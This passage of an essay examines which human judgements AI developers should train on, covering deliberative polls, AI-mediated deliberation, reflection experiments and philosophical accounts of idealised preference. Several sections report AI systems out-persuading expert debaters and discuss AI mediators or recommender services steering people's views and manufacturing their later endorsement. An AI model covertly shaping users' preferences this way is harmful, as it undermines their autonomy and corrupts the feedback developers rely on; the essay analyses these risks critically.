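A defender of standard methods can reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable answers. They can multiply the gap between scores by a consistency parameter k, as in the parcel example, and let k vary by annotator. An annotator whose k is 0 has no effect on the scores, and a larger k gives an annotator's choices more weight. Additional terms can account for the effects of wording or the order of the replies.

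Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but object that the four types of answer need different treatment. They add that inconsistent answers tend towards leniency, which a model of random noise handles badly. The evidence for this tendency is weak, for the reason given above. The first objection is not decisive either, because a model with a separate k for each person and topic could discount non-attitudes without anyone having to identify them.

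The larger problem is estimating k when each person answers each question only once. The natural method, checking how often an annotator's choices match scores learned from everybody, makes someone with firm but unusual values look like someone who answers at random. Repeating questions distinguishes the two, because the person with unusual values will give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which adds $250 to a $5,000 job in their example. That many repeats is enough to identify people who answer at random, but too few for fine distinctions. With 20 repeats, someone who changes her answer 20% of the time could easily appear to do so 10% or 30% of the time.

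With enough repeated measurements of the participant who went from eight facts to one, a model that lets her weights change over time could accurately estimate both her early and her late weights. The model would fit her choices equally well whether the developer called the change fatigue or learning, so the developer would still have to decide which weights to train on.

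## Experiments in which people deliberate before judging

Participants in the kidney study got no new facts between sessions and had nobody to argue with. Political scientists and psychologists have run other experiments in which people get facts, time to think or others to talk to before they give a judgement. Someone who then changes her answer may have learned a fact or worked out what follows from facts she already knew. Or she may have wanted to agree with the people around her, or followed the lead of whoever wrote the briefing or ran the discussion. A developer would have much better reason to train on the new answer in some of these cases than in others.

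### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts who disagree with each other, and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe a large one, "America in One Room", in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas, and all but three completed the event. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after. A control group of 844 people from the same national panel answered essentially the same questions over the same period, without any briefing or organised discussion.

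Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals. The average ratings for five of them were as follows.

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
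| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The control group's views hardly moved. Among participants, the two parties ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues found that the change was statistically significant on 20 compared with the control group. The Green New Deal was one of the exceptions.

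A wish to get along with the other side can't explain all of this. People who only wanted to be agreeable would have met in the middle, but on every proposal in the table both parties moved in the same direction. Support for the savings bond halved among Democrats, and Republicans, who already disliked it, came to dislike it more. Participants also gave their final ratings in confidential questionnaires, and the groups never voted. Still, the weekend did make people friendlier towards the other party, with each side's average rating on a warmth scale rising from about 20 to about 33 or 35. This may have helped them hear the other side's arguments fairly, but it may also have made them more reluctant to reject those arguments.

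It is less clear how much of the change came from new facts and how much from reasoning about them. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested parts of the method separately and found that people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Reading a briefing is therefore not enough, but people may read more carefully when they expect to discuss what they have read. Among the reasons on record, Democrats worried about the cost of several proposals given the national debt, and heard from people in other regions that a single minimum wage doesn't account for local differences. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions shift in deliberation, offers some support for the role of reasons. It links changes of opinion to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, although the link varied with the definition of a good argument. This doesn't establish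 that the arguments caused the changes, since people who argue well may also be people whom others like to agree with.

The organisers could have influenced the result through the briefing papers, the choice of experts and the moderators. An advisory committee with opposing views checked the papers, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. That rating wouldn't reveal whether a briefing left out a good argument, and neither would a comparison with the control group, which received no briefing. Running the same poll with two briefings, written by different committees, would show how much the outcome depends on who writes the briefing. Participants moved to the left on average in four of the five subject areas and to the right on the economy, so a simple political slant is an unlikely explanation for the changes.

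### Ten months later

The same people answered the policy questions again in July 2020, as Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* The researchers combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. By July, the participants' scores had moved much of the way back to their starting point, and the long-term effect on policy views, measured against the control group, seemed to disappear.

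The participants had returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. Their opinions may have drifted back because they forgot the arguments they heard in Dallas, or because they had since heard one side far more often. The new opinions may also have depended on being with the other people in the room, and faded after the participants left. Researchers could partly distinguish these explanations by asking participants in July to recall the arguments for and against each proposal. If those who remembered the arguments had kept their new opinions, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

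Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversion matters for the main purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what the public would recommend after engaging with the competing arguments, while the issues are still fresh. A developer could defend training data collected after deliberation in the same way. But the model would then learn opinions that many of the people who supplied them no longer held a year later. Whether that is a fault depends on which of a person's judgements should count.

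Voting intentions showed a more lasting difference. In October 2020 the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and came to think their own opinions worth hearing. Their analysis accounts for only part of the gap. If voters only switched between the two candidates, a 24-point difference in Biden's lead means that about 12 in every 100 people changed sides. In the whole sample, the only statistically significant route to a Biden vote was through the weekend's changes in policy views, which raised the chance of voting for him by about 2 percentage points.

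### Deliberating about and with chatbots

More recent polls about AI include questions that annotators also answer whenever they compare two replies. In a forum on how chatbots should behave, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who had never used a chatbot were much less willing than users to let one be offensive. The gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after discussion, as both moved towards each other. In November 2025 the lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but open to it if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action.

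Organisers may influence participants in these forums in new ways. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the forum on agents, although academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing papers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's software also uses AI to moderate the discussions. After 166 small groups used the software to discuss chatbots, the lab reported that participants saw AI more positively. They may have learned something that justified the change, or they may just have enjoyed talking with an AI moderator.

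Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, addressed this problem by having all participants, including the control group, talk to a chatbot. They took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room and the forum on chatbots, and had 4,088 Americans rate some of them before and after a conversation with one of six language models. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could subtract the effect of using a chatbot or thinking the questions over.

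The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed the proposals said they had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the original polls tended to gain support here too, but not among the people who talked about travel. Participants had no group to please, so peer pressure can't explain the similarity. Some mixture of new facts, reasoning and the chatbot's influence moved opinion in roughly the same direction as days of discussion had in the original polls.

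But the chatbot conversations didn't narrow the average gap between Democrats and Republicans. The gap shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the original polls, but grew by 0.03 points after the chatbot conversations, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although not significantly more than among the people who discussed travel. This suggests that hearing from opponents in person helps narrow the partisan gap in a way that hearing arguments from a machine does not, but the comparison is rough because a short chat differs from a deliberative poll in many other ways.

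The resemblance in direction may arise because anyone who studies these subjects meets the same good arguments, or because the expert panels share a slant with the models' training text. The six models had very similar effects, which rules out a large difference between companies but not a slant common to all the models. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to reproduce the polls' results, and point out that chatbots may change minds by a very different process.

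### An AI that drafts common ground

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group. Each member first writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second, a reward model, predicts how strongly the members will endorse each one. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the machine revises it.

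According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, who rated the machine's statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that revised statements won more approval than the first versions, even after allowing for the extra time and effort members had put in. The groups also ended less divided than they began.

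Members may have become less divided because they learned that their opponents had sensible reasons. But they learned about those reasons largely through wording that the machine had selected to get their endorsement, so their agreement is weak evidence that their reasons supported the same conclusion. Suppose one member wants to ban cars from a city centre and another wants to keep the roads open for deliveries. Both might endorse a statement that the centre should be "pleasant and accessible for everyone" without either changing their mind.

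The machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but its revisions after the criticisms tended to give minority views more than their share. This could protect minorities from being outvoted, but it could equally lead a majority to endorse a statement further from its own opinion than it realised. Either way, the balance came from the machine's design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a similar criticism that Palomo Hernández made in 2025, that the system's objective, training data and method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe objected in the same year that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. On his reading of Habermas, consensus is a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, and discussion shouldn't be organised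 to reach it.

These objections would apply even if everyone liked the results. The people who agree to take part may also be more open to an AI's influence than the general public. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### When the guide is a skilled persuader

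Researchers now know fairly well how far an AI could lead people in such a discussion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy position from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the positions that everyone argued for, and the researchers had paid them to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI raised it by about 13. Of the people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

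The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received hours of further coaching. The effect also extended beyond stated opinions. In a separate experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

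This makes the effect of new facts hard to separate from the mediator's influence. The AI's instructions fixed the conclusion before the conversation began, and with different instructions it could have looked for facts that supported the opposite one. An observer would still see a person learn many things, consider them and change her mind, as the participants did in Dallas. Asking her whether she had learned something wouldn't reveal the mediator's influence, because she could truthfully say that she had.

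A mediator that isn't trying to persuade should have less effect, and Hewitt and colleagues found smaller shifts than earlier experiments in which researchers told models to persuade. But a mediator still chooses which consideration to raise next and how to phrase it. This matters for proposals to have an AI talk with people about their reasons before recording their preferences. If the AI nudges everyone towards the opinions it learned in training, the next model will learn those opinions from the new labels, and the developer will mistake them for people's considered judgements.

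An AI guide that helps people deliberate may also sway their judgements. A developer could measure this risk by randomly assigning people to guides with different leanings. If people's final judgements differ by guide, the guides have influenced them, and the size of the difference shows by how much. If the judgements don't differ, the guides could still all share a slant.

### Thinking alone

Someone who reflects alone has no group to please or mediator to follow, so a change of mind is more likely to come from her own reasoning. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested the theory that judgements based on moral rules come from quick emotional reactions, while judgements that aim at the best overall result come from reflection. Before presenting a set of moral dilemmas, they gave some people the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles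 whose obvious answer is wrong. One puzzle asks how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. People who took the test first gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, more often accepting harm to one person for a greater benefit to others.

FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat the study, published in 2018 and 2023, and records both as failures. In the 2023 attempt, people who saw the puzzles before the dilemmas did not give more utilitarian answers. Even a successful replication would have been hard to interpret. A puzzle with an obvious but wrong answer may encourage people to reason, but it may also lead them to think the experimenter wants them to distrust their first reaction to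 the dilemmas.

Paxton and colleagues also found that people who reflected more on the puzzles gave more utilitarian answers. This correlation could arise even if reflection had no effect on anyone, since people who enjoy puzzles may differ from others in many ways.

A different way of prompting reflection gave a different result. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. Reflection may therefore not move moral judgement in a single direction, and a developer who asks annotators to reflect should expect the wording of the request to affect their judgements.

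### Reasons and strawberry jam

Reflection can also make some judgements worse, at least when they are measured against those of experts. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating every attribute is close to what a judge does when marking a reply against a rubric, so the result is a reason to doubt that using a list of criteria always improves an overall verdict.

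The students in the jam experiment learned no new facts and took part in no discussion. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that introspection drew students' attention to features that stood out but had little to do with quality. A student who likes a jam may find its lumps easier to describe than its taste. If she then bases her rating on the lumps, she has constructed a preference in response to the request for reasons, even though the reasoning is her own. Annotators face much the same task when an interface makes them justify each choice.

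The experts are a questionable standard, however. They may know which jam is best made, but a student who prefers a sweeter one isn't mistaken about what she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) believe that thinking about reasons can do harm, but they accept that a change of attitude afterwards doesn't by itself show that it did, and that one could even call the new attitude better informed and less impulsive. They say such changes are most likely when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, and when a reason against their first feeling happens to be on their mind. An experienced nurse explaining her choice between two pieces of advice on changing a dressing would therefore be at less risk than a student explaining her choice of jam.

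### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers should make more reliable judgements than other people if practice at reasoning helps. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested them on two well-known problems in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. In one, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. In the other, participants choose between a sure programme and a gamble to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. Some read that the sure programme will save 200 people and others read that 400 will die, a change in wording like replacing a survival rate with a mortality rate.

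The description and order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as those of academics in other fields. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce either effect.

Two descriptions of the same programme give no reason to choose differently, and neither does the order of the cases. At least some of the philosophers must therefore have given answers that they would not have given under the other wording or order. The presentation of the questions was enough to change their answers without new facts or social pressure, and thinking longer did not correct this. That is a problem for anyone who expects reflection to remove the effects of how a question was asked.

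Participants in this experiment reflected only during a short pause in a questionnaire. The results are therefore little evidence of what a philosopher would conclude after a month of work, or after a colleague had shown her both descriptions side by side. But most annotators could expect little more than a pause and an instruction to think again.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), philosophers judged a series of scenarios and then said whether they endorsed related general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, on which harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the scenarios substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed, not just how they judged the scenarios. They may have adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just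 given. This is a normal part of moral reasoning and makes a person's views more coherent, but here those views depended partly on the arbitrary order of the scenarios.

For a developer, this is a more serious problem than a single biased answer. Varying the order of cases across annotators balances out the bias in the average, but each annotator may still adopt a principle she would have rejected if she had seen the cases in another order. If the developer then asks for her principles as well as her choices, the two will support each other and both will depend on the order.

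### More stable, more alike, better informed

There is good evidence that deliberation informs people. Participants in deliberative polls typically know more about the issues afterwards, and those who went to Dallas still knew more about politics in general than the control group ten months later. Whether deliberation also brings people's views closer together depends on how they deliberate. Discussion between Republicans and Democrats brought them closer on most of the issues that had divided them, while separate conversations with chatbots did not.

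There is less reason to think that deliberation makes judgements more stable. Opinions from the Dallas weekend mostly didn't last until the following summer, and the order of the cases still affected philosophers' judgements after a pause for thought. None of these experiments measured response instability before and after deliberation, which would require repeating questions as the kidney study did. People who have deliberated may waver less from day to day, even if their views drift over a year.

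A judgement could have all of these qualities without being better. Suppose the man with the wedding speech spends an hour with an adviser who gives him ten true reasons to keep the story about the bride's former boyfriend and no reason to cut it. He is better informed than before. He may hold firmly to his view until the wedding, and his friends may all come to agree with him if they talk to the same adviser. None of this would make telling the story a good idea. To show that his judgement had improved, someone would need a standard to measure it against, like the one the experts' ratings were meant to provide for jam. People disagree about what that standard is for a wedding speech, or for how a chatbot should treat two users who want different things.

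## Which judgement should count

Where no expert can say which judgement is better, philosophers have tried to base a standard on the judgement the person would make under better conditions. They disagree about what those conditions are and whether anyone could meet them.

### Calm judges and experienced judges

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from the judgements people make when their sense of justice is likely to work well. He sets aside those they make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He calls the rest considered judgements, and even these can be revised. Suppose a woman believes that promises always bind, but is also sure that she may miss a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital. She has to change the principle or the judgement, and will probably weaken the principle. When her principles and judgements fit together, she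 has reached what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. In his fuller version, she also considers the main rival principles and the arguments for them.

A person who starts with prejudices could use Rawls's method and end up with a consistent system of prejudices. Rawls's defenders can answer that the method exposes her to rival principles and arguments that her prejudices didn't produce, and that critics who reject the result must rely on their own judgements too. This is a good defence of the method as the best one available, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses it will reach the same judgements.

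In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, and that the majority decides when these judges differ. A contented fool's preference doesn't count, because he knows only his own side of the question. Hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing the consequences of an output, applies a similar idea to training data.

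Some people who know both pleasures choose the one Mill considered lower. He answered that they no longer had the capacity for the higher one, which people easily lose if they don't use it. But if the only sign of that loss is that they chose the lower pleasure, no choice could count against Mill. His defender needs separate evidence of the loss, such as whether a former opera-goer can still tell a good performance from a poor one.

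### The better-informed self

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a thing is good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every fact that could affect the desire. The facts come from logic, accepted science and publicly available evidence, and nobody tells the person what to value. A man who wants to be famous might stop wanting it after picturing photographers outside his house every morning.

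Peter Railton changed the question to what a person's fully informed self would want their actual self to want. He did so because what an informed person wants for herself may not suit someone who lacks her information. Someone who knows a city by heart doesn't need a map of it, for example, but a visitor does. In Railton's own example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

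Loeb (1995) attributes part of the appeal of such theories to the intuition that a person's good should be connected to what could motivate her. David Enoch objected in 2005 that if desires make things good, it is unclear why the desires should be improved first. The passage is quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate by the writer Gwern. In his analogy, Enoch says we make sure a watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, even with a flat battery.

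The best reply is that a desire can rest on a false belief about its object. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Telling him this corrects his belief about the drink, and his own tastes still determine what he wants. The same reply applies to the man who misjudged fame. It is less convincing for someone who knew exactly what an option was like and lost interest only after going over the facts fifty times.

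### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Velleman objects to Brandt's method because people can represent the same fact in different ways, which affect their desires differently. A surgeon could present a 10% risk of death with a number, a drawing of ten patients with one crossed out, or a film of a funeral. All three are accurate. Brandt can't recommend the film on the grounds that it gives death its proper weight, since that would bring in a value his method was supposed to do without. He could have the patient consider all three and keep only the desires that survive each of them, but then some questions may have no answer.

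Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One reason he gives is that a person may have to live a life to learn some things about it, so an informed judge would have to live every life she compares. *Against utilitarianism* describes two ways she might do this. She could remember each life as she starts the next, but then she would enter a sheltered villager's life with memories of a city career and couldn't experience the village as the villager does. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts from inside the different lives might conflict, and she would need some further way to reconcile them.

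Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubts that one person could appreciate all her possible lives from a single viewpoint. The ambition that lets someone enjoy a fierce competition may stop her from appreciating a quiet life by the sea. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations full-information theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

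Several replies accept a less perfect judge. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa argues that the judge can assess a life without adopting its viewpoint, and Stephen Campbell proposes that she compare lives in pairs and accept an accurate but imprecise ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Gwern adds that requiring a judge who never errs would rule out every moral theory, because any judge can get a question wrong. Murphy suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape Sobel's criticism.

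For practical purposes, a developer who prefers an informed annotator's label to a hurried one doesn't seem to need an annotator who knows everything. But someone still has to decide how much information is enough, and the verdict may change with the limit they choose. Loeb objected to Brandt's limit, which counts only the science of a person's own day, because it makes what is good for her depend on when she lives.

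### Why the actual person should listen

Even if a fully informed self could exist, Rosati doubts that its judgements would have authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, calls this self an "Ideal Advisor" and reports that Rosati starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Suppose learning everything about war would harden a pacifist so much that her informed self recommended a career selling weapons. She could fairly object that the advice comes from someone she hopes never to become.

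Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, takes Rosati's complaint to be that these theories identify a person with her current motives, which leaves no proper way to ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. The pacifist's wish not to become hardened would then help shape the advice. This answers much of the complaint, though the wish might disappear as she learned more.

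A further reply limits what the advisor can recommend. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that an informed self can reasonably want a person to want only what that person could rationally come to want, given the information the informed self could reliably convey. Lonnie can understand an explanation of dehydration, but he couldn't take on a desire justified only by a lifetime of experiences that nobody could describe to him. Before replacing an annotator's choice with the one she would supposedly make if better informed, a developer could apply a similar test by giving her the information and asking again.

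### Experiences that change the judge

Some choices change the preferences a person would use to judge them. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people what they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her main example is having a first child. A woman without children can't know what being a parent would be like for her, and becoming one may replace the preferences she would use to decide. Mill's test doesn't settle which preferences should count, because parents have lived both with and without children but compare the two using preferences that parenthood has changed.

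Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* starts with someone who knows she will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't, so she will regret either choice. The opposite can happen with the choice to have children, because a woman might be glad to be a parent if she had a child and equally glad to be childless if she didn't. Testing whether she would later endorse her choice rules out both options in the first case and allows both in the second, so the test doesn't tell her what to do in either case.

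One good reply to Paul is that people can use evidence about others. A woman who can't imagine parenthood can still find out how satisfied people like her have been with it. Richard Pettigrew proposes that a decision should give some weight to a person's past, present and future preferences. This makes such choices manageable, but the right weights remain open to dispute. Paul suggests that someone can choose by asking whether she wants to discover the new life and the person she would become.

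### Two arguments in opposite orders

Reflection can also lead a person to different views depending on what she happens to hear first. Suppose Ruth is working out what doctors should tell dying patients. She starts with three convictions, each with a number for how firmly she holds it.

- Patients are entitled to the truth (6).
- Doctors should spare people pointless distress (5).
- Nobody should decide for another adult what she can bear (4).

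The argument about entitlement shows that a doctor who keeps quiet to spare a patient distress denies her a truth she is entitled to. The argument about bearing bad news shows that he also decides for her what she can bear. Both arguments are sound, but each shows only that two of Ruth's convictions conflict. She has to decide which to give up, and she keeps the firmer one. She then adjusts her smaller opinions to fit it, and their support makes it firmer by 3.

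| Argument Ruth hears first | Convictions left after it | Convictions left after both |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlement | Truth 9, not deciding for others 4 | Truth 9, not deciding for others 4 |
| Bearing bad news | Sparing distress 8, truth 6 | Sparing distress 11 |

If Ruth hears the argument about entitlement first, she gives up the aim of sparing distress, and the other argument then has no effect. She concludes that doctors should tell patients everything. If she hears the arguments in the opposite order, she favours sparing distress over each rival in turn, and concludes that doctors should keep quiet when the news can only hurt.

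Both conclusions are stable. If Ruth reopens the question after the first sequence, the convictions she kept outweigh the one she dropped by 13 to 5. After the second, they outweigh it by 11 to 10. More reflection of the same kind therefore won't lead her to the same conclusion in both cases.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can say that Ruth should have considered all three convictions before giving any up. Truth and not deciding for others would then have outweighed sparing distress by 10 to 5, whichever argument she heard first. This is a good reason to show people the main considerations together before asking for a verdict. But this defence relies on how firmly she held each conviction before reflecting, which may itself depend on the order in which she met earlier arguments, and nobody can consider every relevant argument at once. Order does affect real judgements, as it did for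 the philosophers whose principles depended on the order of the cases.

If both endpoints are stable, there may be no fact about which is Ruth's considered judgement. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly concludes that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and others recommend the other. One could instead consider many sequences of arguments Ruth might go through and accept the most common result, but someone would have to choose the sequences and explain why the judgement most possible Ruths reach should have authority over the actual Ruth.

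A developer can still use what the endpoints share. Both versions of Ruth may agree, for instance, that a doctor must not lie to a patient who asks directly. Where they disagree, the developer can let the patient decide how much to hear. The developer would struggle to defend choosing the order that leads to a favoured answer and then presenting that answer as Ruth's considered judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a goal he proposed in 2004 for a very powerful AI, relies on agreement of this kind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these extrapolated wishes converged and hold back where they didn't. Gwern notes the resemblance to Brandt's theory and suggests that criticisms of one may apply to the other. A commenter distinguishes the two because the AI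 might consult extrapolated people to find the right ethical theory without defining a good life as whatever those people would approve of.

Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so nobody knows how much people would agree. It is also unclear which changes would count as improvements. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they wished it to. If their present wishes determine the method, those wishes are not corrected, even though they may be as ill-informed as any others. If their later wishes determine it, almost any method can win approval, just as someone who joins a sect after a month in isolation will often say that the month opened her eyes.

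### Systems that change the people they serve

An AI system that talks to someone every day can change that person's preferences even if it doesn't extrapolate them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes how Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this in 2024. A standard model of a learning system has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead made the person's reward function part of the situation the system acts on, so an action can change both what happens and the standard for judging it.

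Suppose a woman uses a video service for ten evenings. At first she values an evening of news at 6 and an evening of rumours at 2. One evening of rumours changes her tastes, and afterwards she values news at 1 and rumours at 9.

| Preferences used to judge | Ten evenings of news | Ten evenings of rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 60 | 20 |
| Those she has each evening | 60 | 83 |
| Those she has after watching rumours | 10 | 90 |

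News is the better choice only by the preferences she starts with. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues found that existing methods implicitly differ in which judgement they count. Methods that learn from demonstrations favour early preferences, typical recommender systems favour immediate engagement, and RLHF favours later or retrospective evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets a system take an action only if it is at least as good as inaction by every one of the person's possible reward functions. If inaction means leaving her with the news, this rule blocks the rumours, because her original preferences give the rumours 20 and the news 60. But ten evenings of piano lessons might have the same scores for someone who dislikes the first lesson and comes to love playing, so the rule would block the lessons too. Inaction always satisfies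 the rule, and Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend it.

They propose that a system should try to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, within constraints. One of these, "reflective endorsement", requires that her dissatisfaction stay below a set limit when she looks back on the whole course of events with the preferences she has at the end.

That constraint allows the rumours as well as the piano lessons. By the end, the woman values what happened at 90 and the alternative at 10, and she may be sincerely grateful, but the service produced her endorsement by changing the standard she judges by.

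Kanwal and Tran's other constraints are meant to prevent this kind of result:

- The system may move her preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline. One limit applies at each moment and another to the total over time.
- It must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term commitments.
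- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

If change at each moment were limited to one point, the service couldn't raise the value of rumours from 2 to 9 in one evening, but it could over seven, which is why the total matters. Kanwal and Tran calculate the total by adding up the distance from the baseline at every moment, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget. A one-point change that lasts a hundred evenings adds 100 to the total, while a seven-point change that lasts ten adds 70. Good teaching is supposed to last, so a budget strict enough to stop the rumours could also stop the piano teacher's.

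The choice of baseline can solve this. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. But whoever chooses the baseline then decides much of what counts as acceptable influence. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system that pushed a person towards one extreme or its opposite, with equal chances, could leave the average unchanged and stay within the limits. Measuring the distance separately for each possible course of events would fix this.

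The rule about factual errors would stop false rumours, but not someone like the wedding speech adviser, who gave only true reasons, all on one side. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch that leaves the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline open, and they report no trial. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing course is harmful, as with an addiction.

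A developer could also ask for the woman's consent before the ten evenings begin, by showing her an honest description of how the videos or the lessons would change her and asking whether she accepts the change. She might well agree to the lessons and refuse the rumours. Requiring both prior consent and later endorsement would make endorsement harder to manufacture, but it would also let her present self veto changes she can't yet understand, such as Paul's.

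### Standards fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that broadly useful systems should not take preferences as their target, because preferences change with time and context. They argue that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A good editor tells the man that his speech is ten minutes too long, whether he will welcome this in the evening or only the next morning. A standard for video services could forbid them from cultivating a taste for rumours in their users, even if the users ended up pleased.

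The user's preferences still matter within the role. An editor needs to know whether the man wants his speech to be funny or moving. People also have to judge which standards are good, and those judgements can depend on information and order just as Ruth's did.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on agreement among people whose values differ. The two versions of Ruth could both accept a rule that doctors should ask patients how much they want to know, without settling whether truth matters more than sparing distress. The rule's authority would come partly from the fairness of the negotiation, and people who had no part in it could reasonably object.

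Role standards would also change what developers ask annotators. The question could be which reply a good editor would give, rather than which one the man would like better. The man's mood that evening would then no longer decide the label, but the annotator's own judgement could still change by the next day.

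## Methods that change how much each label counts

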